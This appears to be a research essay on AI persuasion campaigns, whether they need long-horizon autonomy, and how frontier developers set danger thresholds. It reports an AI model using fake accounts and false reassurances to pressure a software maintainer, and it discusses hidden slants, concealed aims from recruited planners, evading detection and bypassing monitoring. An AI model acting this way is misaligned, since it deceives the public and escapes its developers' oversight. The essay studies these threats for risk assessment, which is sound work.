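Most of the long-horizon work here goes into building the distribution channel. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so growing to more than 1.2 billion took a large company about three years. But the company did that work to sell a product, and adding a slant would require almost no extra planning. This makes the slanted assistant the strongest of the counterexamples. If a lasting shift of half a point in national opinion is dangerous,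 then an AI system with hardly any long-horizon capability can be dangerous. The claim that sustained influence campaigns depend on long-horizon capability can therefore hold only for campaigns that must find an audience and react to it.

OpenAI is now giving ChatGPT some capabilities a plain chatbot lacks. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", personal agents that are always on, watch a user's email and calendar, and act without a prompt. An owner who wanted to influence people through such agents could choose when to contact them as well as what to tell them.

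### One conversation with the right person

A persuader might need only one conversation if the other person is powerful enough. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls the leaders of AI companies the "first and most obvious targets". Persuading a newspaper editor or the head of a social network could also change what millions of people read.

In the summer of 2026, a failed attempt to get one software maintainer to approve a harmful change showed how much work a single target can involve. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted the change from one false account and endorsed it from another. Mythos 5 then sent the maintainer emails urging approval and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions.

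Powerful people also rarely decide alone. If a decision needs the agreement of three people and a persuader has an independent 30 per cent chance with each, the persuader will convince all three only 2.7 per cent of the time. The odds are much better when any one of many people will do. With an independent 3 per cent chance of persuading each of 100 maintainers, the persuader has a 95 per cent chance of persuading at least one. Each attempt can be short, though maintainers who refuse may warn the others.

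The decision determines who does the long-horizon work, if any is needed. If an editor agrees to take a new line on immigration, the editor's staff will plan and publish the articles for years, so the target's own organisation does the work. If someone releases a secret file or sends a bank transfer, no further work is needed. These one-off decisions can be dangerous even if the AI has no long-horizon capability, although they are closer to fraud or sabotage than to mass influence.

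### Many short-lived agents

A campaign could also use agents that each work for an hour and leave notes for the next. Suppose a campaign needs 60 such handovers, and at each one the new agent has a 2 per cent chance of misreading the plan and spoiling it. The plan survives all 60 only 30 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that three agents read the notes separately and follow the majority. The plan then fails at a handover only if at least two of them misread it, which happens about 0.12 per cent of the time. It survives all 60 handovers 93 per cent of the time, so a group can be much more reliable than any of its members.

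But copies of the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If half of the risk at each handover comes from errors that all three agents share, the plan survives only about 54 per cent of the time. Adding more copies would hardly help, because they would make those same errors.

Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how realistic it is that AI could persuade people to weaken human control of AI systems. Those who gave low ratings often pointed to obstacles such as the difficulty of coordinating many AI instances over a long time, while those who gave high ratings tended to assume that the AI had overcome them. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but their answers suggest that they disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about coordination.

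If a group of agents uses shared notes and voting rules to pursue a goal for two months and revise its plan as results come in, the group has long-horizon agentic capability, even if each member stops after an hour. Such a group would disprove only the idea that a single agent must have the capability by itself. Short-lived agents that share no notes can still add volume to a campaign by all posting the same slogan, but they can't give it a strategy.

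### Why the answer depends on the actor

A person who uses AI and an AI system acting alone would need different things to follow the same route.

| Route | A person who uses AI needs | An AI system acting alone needs |
|---|---|---|
| People plan, the model writes | A small staff | Recruits |
| Software runs the routine | A programmer on call | To write the program, pay for computers and make repairs unnoticed |
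| Slanted assistant | Control of the company or its model | The same slant in every copy, hidden from the developer |
| One decisive person | An introduction | A way to reach the person, perhaps under a false name |
| Many short-lived agents | Someone to restart them when they go wrong | Notes that later agents can find and will trust |

Political parties, companies and governments already have nearly everything in the middle column, so their capacity for dangerous influence depends little on long-horizon AI. A better agent would save them money and let them run more separate plans, but they can manage with a weak one. This doesn't by itself make disaster likely. Kokotajlo, whose essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a future of this kind, expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve as well.

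An AI system acting alone depends more on long-horizon capability, since most of the right-hand column requires it to keep up a deception or maintain something over time. The slanted assistant is an important exception. If training had left a model with a lasting preference, every copy would slant its answers the same way in every conversation, without any plan or communication between them. Such a model might shift opinion on a subject its users often ask about. Turning that shift into a particular law or appointment would be much harder, because somebody would have to work out which opinions mattered and when.

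### Could an AI system persuade people to plan for it?

An AI system that can't plan well might recruit people who can. Suppose it writes to 10,000 people with experience of political campaigns and one in a thousand agrees to help, giving it ten helpers. If a fifth of them give up each week, one or two will still be working after eight weeks, and one good planner may be enough. But if one in 500 of the people contacted reports the approach, 20 reports will reach the authorities or the press.

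The Internet Research Agency got free advice about "purple states" from a Texas activist, and a model could probably hold the same conversation today. But the agency's managers could tell that the advice was good and had the means to follow it. A poor planner may not be able to tell good advice from bad advice given confidently until the campaign fails.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can persuade strangers to plan an influence campaign, which takes weeks of skilled work and gives them time to wonder who is behind it. In experiments, AI has persuaded people to sign petitions, give away part of a £1 bonus and install an app, but each of these takes a few minutes at most.

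Money could replace some of the persuasion needed to recruit people, since consultants plan campaigns for clients they hardly know. An AI system would need funds it could spend freely. OpenAI's dots can buy things online, but the user has to confirm every payment. The system would also have to brief the consultant, answer questions consistently and notice if the work stopped. These tasks are easier than planning the campaign, so recruitment reduces the agentic capability the system needs but doesn't remove the need for it.

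The easiest people for an AI system to recruit would be those who already share its aim. A movement of such people would have its own planners, and the system would only have to offer help. If no human group shared the aim, the system would have to hide it from the planners it recruited for as long as they worked, which would take the same memory and consistency as maintaining any other persona.

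## Should persuasion and autonomy have separate danger thresholds?

People can supply the planning that a model lacks, so a model's danger depends partly on who uses it. Developers have to set capability thresholds before they know who that will be. If they set separate thresholds for persuasion and autonomy, they could miss a model that is fairly good at both. But under a single threshold for the combination, they could release a highly persuasive model with little autonomy, and a political party's campaign staff could do the planning for it.

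### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion and model autonomy as separate risks, each with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version from that April, no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm,
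- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm,
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,
- new, in that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and
- immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criteria they fail. The most likely one is severity, because a campaign that swings a referendum could do lasting damage without killing anyone or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Measurability may have been another problem, because the result of a nine-minute chat doesn't closely predict what a campaign could achieve. Anthropic's simulated campaigns, which came a year later, partly address that problem. Persuasion seems to meet the requirement that the harm be new more easily, since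 a model can hold thousands of conversations for far less than people would charge.

OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It planned to handle these risks through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "Research Category", OpenAI's label for risks that need more study before it sets thresholds for them.

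Long-range autonomy became a Research Category. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a "High" threat, such as a cyberattack, through a long series of actions without human direction. The definition includes successful social engineering where the attack needs it, so persuasion can still count as one of the agent's tools. But persuasion no longer has its own High level, so an agent that could run an influence campaign but not a cyberattack seems to fall outside the definition.

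In the same document, OpenAI warns that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI is describing a coupled threat, though it doesn't use that term, and it could describe persuasion and autonomy the same way if it tracked persuasion.

OpenAI has promised to revise the framework but does not appear to have restored persuasion to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described new monitoring, alignment and security measures without mentioning persuasion. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework to its newest model. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as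 work in progress. The Model Spec has changed more. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised it in October around five values. One is human agency, and the revised text instructs models to help users make their own decisions.

### What the frameworks test

OpenAI had already brought manipulation back into its rules through a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. The framework explains how OpenAI complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It also sets a much lower bar for severe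 harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

This definition covers campaigns, but OpenAI has no matching test. It sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The cyber tiers refer to long-running, stealthy campaigns, so the company does consider endurance for attacks on computer networks. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

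There is a good case for monitoring because it can provide evidence that no test of the model could, such as one account ordering 50 fake comments every morning for a month. But an investigator would see this pattern only after the campaign had begun, and would not see it at all if the operator used an open model or divided the work among several companies.

Anthropic also uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the EU Code, but tests for manipulation before release. Two developers can therefore adopt very different arrangements under the same Code, though regulators could still object to one of them. Judging from OpenAI's definition, the risk the Code addresses includes campaigns but is not limited to them.

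Anthropic sets two tiers for campaigns, and only the second requires persuasive ability. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 requires both the nearly autonomous operation described earlier and the ability to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the target's awareness.

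Anthropic's simulation measures only the first half of Tier 2 well. Tier 2 requires both halves, so it was reasonable to call Mythos 5.1's high score inconclusive. If either capability alone counted as dangerous, the same score might have met the threshold.

A campaign could also meet the limit of 10 per cent human oversight with a model that did no strategic planning, if oversight is measured in hours. In the earlier illustration, staff spent 4,000 hours on conversations and a manager spent 128 hours on strategy. If a model took over every conversation and the manager kept making every strategic decision, the human share would be 128 of 4,128 hours, or about 3 per cent. Counting decisions instead of hours would give a very different result.

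Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September of that year. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Because the threshold concerns the effect on people, a chatbot that changed minds in one session could meet it, and so could a swarm that took two months. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks as a form of misuse, and covers misalignment and automated AI research in a separate section.

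Google DeepMind's published test resembles a conversation more than a campaign. Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment that measures people's attitudes before and after, with a comparison group without AI and two AI conditions, only one of which involves explicit steering. The researchers also look for changes in behaviour. Unlike Anthropic's simulation, this test involves real people, but it doesn't show whether the model could find them, keep their attention or replace a suspended account. Each company could learn a good deal from running the other's tests.

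### Three rules for danger

Suppose we could score persuasiveness and long-horizon agentic capability from 0 to 10, with 7 counting as high for each. There are at least three ways to decide when a model is dangerous:

- *Either:* at least one score is 7 or more.
- *Both:* each score is 7 or more.
- *Combined:* the two scores multiplied together come to 35 or more.

All the numbers are invented. Multiplication is a natural choice for the combined rule because a campaign's effect depends on how many people it reaches and how much it influences each of them. Agentic capability mainly helps with reach and persistence.

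| Model | Persuasion | Agentic capability | Either | Both | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive but short-lived | 9 | 2 | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Not dangerous (18) |
| Capable but unpersuasive agent | 3 | 9 | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Not dangerous (27) |
| Fairly good at both | 6 | 6 | Not dangerous | Not dangerous | Dangerous (36) |

The persuasive model might win almost any ten-minute argument but retain no memory of it. The agent might run a thousand accounts for two months but fill them with dull posts. The either rule flags both models but misses the third, which may be the most likely product of ordinary progress.

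Under the necessity claim from the first section, no amount of persuasiveness is dangerous until agentic capability passes a fixed point, which leads to the both rule. The combined rule lets a higher score on one capability make up for a lower score on the other. A model that scores 5 for agentic capability reaches the danger threshold with a 7 for persuasion, while one that scores 7 needs only a 5.

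OpenAI's 2023 framework and Google DeepMind's threshold fit the "either" rule, because each sets a danger level for persuasion alone. Anthropic's Tier 2 fits the "both" rule. None of the frameworks described here uses a combined threshold, probably because nobody knows how many points on an attitude scale should count as much as an extra hour of time horizon.

All three rules can mislead if a developer scores only the model. A party whose staff plan at level 8 can use the persuasive but short-lived model to run an operation that scores 9 for persuasion and 8 for autonomy, which is dangerous under every rule. An unpersuasive agent can also have another model write its posts or choose among possible replies. Choosing among replies worked well for a small open model in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. If persuasion is that easy to add, a developer can't safely assume that an unpersuasive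 agent will stay unpersuasive.

This is the best argument for keeping a separate persuasion threshold for models that anyone can use. Some of those users will already have planners. The secretly slanted assistant also supports a separate threshold, because it needs hardly any agentic capability. The "both" rule and the combined rule are more plausible for an AI system acting alone, though such a system might also use a separate persuasive model.

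A developer could use the idea behind the combined rule without settling the exchange rate or finding a common unit, as long as it agreed that the two results affect each other. Whenever a new model was much better at long tasks, the developer could repeat its persuasion tests and lower the score that triggers stronger safeguards. After a large gain in persuasiveness, it could do the same with its long-task tests.

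### Do the two capabilities rise together?

The choice of rule would matter much less if persuasion and agentic capability always improved at the same rate. A developer could then measure whichever was easier and infer the other.

Very few models have both a campaign score and a published time horizon. Anthropic's tables contain only Claude models, and some of METR's estimates are for models with no campaign score, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview has both, but its time horizon is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The newer campaign scores also use a different scale, so researchers can't simply plot them on the same graph as the older scores.

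Anthropic's descriptions of its models allow a rougher comparison. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long-horizon knowledge work, but Opus 5's campaign scores were only 2.5 and 2 points higher out of 32. Anthropic also listed long-horizon work among the largest gains of Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, and the campaign scores rose by 5.5 and 5 points. Campaign execution thus seems to improve as models get better at long-horizon work, but not at a steady rate.

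Autonomy may not be a single capability either. Mythos 5.1 scored near the top of the campaign test when Anthropic considered it well below the company's human researchers and engineers. A model could therefore become able to run influence campaigns before it reaches an autonomy threshold based on AI research, because campaigns may need less originality than research.

Persuasion in a single conversation has grown slowly with scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that it rose 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, scale alone would need more than 10,000 times the compute to close the gap between their average effect and that of their best combinations of model, prompt and training. Time horizons, by contrast, went from almost five hours for Opus 4.5 to the limit of METR's tasks for Mythos Preview in roughly six months.

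Those figures have no common unit, so they don't prove that agentic capability is improving faster in any way that matters to a campaign. They do suggest that persuasiveness and agentic capability can improve at different rates. General ability probably improves both, as Bostrom expected, but post-training can favour one. For example, a developer can train a model to be persuasive without teaching it to manage a project, or train a coding agent without making it more persuasive.

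This also bears on a recent proposal for a single limit on overall capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. They would measure this mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could also miss much of post-training's effect on persuasiveness. The other evaluations would have to identify models that are unusually good at influence for their general capability.

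### Which danger would come first?

Each rule implies a different sequence of events, depending on which capability improves first.

| Rule | If persuasion leads | If agentic capability leads |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Fraud and slanted assistants do serious harm before AI can run a campaign | Automated campaigns do serious harm with ordinary posts |
| Both | Chatbots win arguments but do little harm until agents catch up | Campaigns run smoothly but change few minds until persuasion catches up |
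| Combined | Harm grows with each gain in planning | Harm grows with each gain in persuasion |

Under the combined rule, a developer who tracks the two capabilities separately gets the least warning. If both scores rise from 4 to 6, each has grown by half and is still below 7, but their product has more than doubled, from 16 to 36, and crossed the danger line.

A more reassuring prediction is that early failures would warn the public before a competent autonomous campaign appeared. If campaigns need long-horizon capability, operators will probably hand control to AI agents before the agents are ready. We should then see personas that contradict themselves, easily detected networks and plans that collapse within weeks. This prediction depends on operators being impatient, because a patient one would find the same mistakes in a private simulation.

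The dated results give some support to the view, close to Altman's in 2023, that persuasion came first. The most useful single case is Claude Opus 4.6, which raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers. Yet its helpful-only version met an average of only 44 per cent of the criteria in Anthropic's simulated campaigns.

But the fundraising experiment compared Opus 4.6 with people, whereas the simulation compared it with a checklist. A skilled human team might also miss many of the 70 criteria, and Anthropic has published no human score. So although Opus 4.6 was better than professionals at one short task, we can't say it was worse than them at running a campaign.

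Campaign scores also rose quickly. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real operation. On 1 September, 39 days later, it could no longer rule out that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the Tier 2 threshold. If persuasion did develop ahead of autonomy, the gap may have been too short for anyone to observe a period when AI was persuasive but poor at running campaigns.

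Real operations provide little evidence for the prediction about clumsy campaigns. Most of the nine operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 attracted few readers, but people planned them, so their failure is better evidence about the operators and their distribution than about autonomous agents. The closest match is a failed attempt by AI agents that summer to pressure a software maintainer. However, one incident during a test is not enough to establish a pattern, and the agents targeted one person rather than public opinion.

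### Would anyone notice the failures?

A failed campaign may leave almost no trace. If its posts get a dozen views and the platform deletes the accounts as ordinary spam, nobody has much reason to investigate. Suppose 50 clumsy autonomous campaigns had already failed and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of appearing in a public report. The chance that no report mentioned any of them would be 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰). If each had a 10 per cent chance of appearing, that would fall to about half a per cent. The absence of visible failures is therefore strong evidence that few campaigns have failed only if investigators catch a fair share of those that do.

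Successful campaigns may be even harder to find, since a competent agent would hide its links to the operator. Suppose there were 50 clumsy campaigns and 10 competent ones, and investigators exposed 20 per cent of the clumsy ones and 2 per cent of the competent ones. The public would learn of about ten clumsy campaigns and would have an 82 per cent chance of hearing about no competent ones. Clumsy campaigns would then seem to have come first, even if both kinds had begun at the same time.

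Developers can partly get around this problem because they can see every failed run in a simulation. They could publish the failures along with the median score, to show whether agents lose campaigns because they forget details, choose poor strategies or write unconvincing posts. Anthropic's current test won't be useful for this much longer, because the company's best model now rarely fails it.
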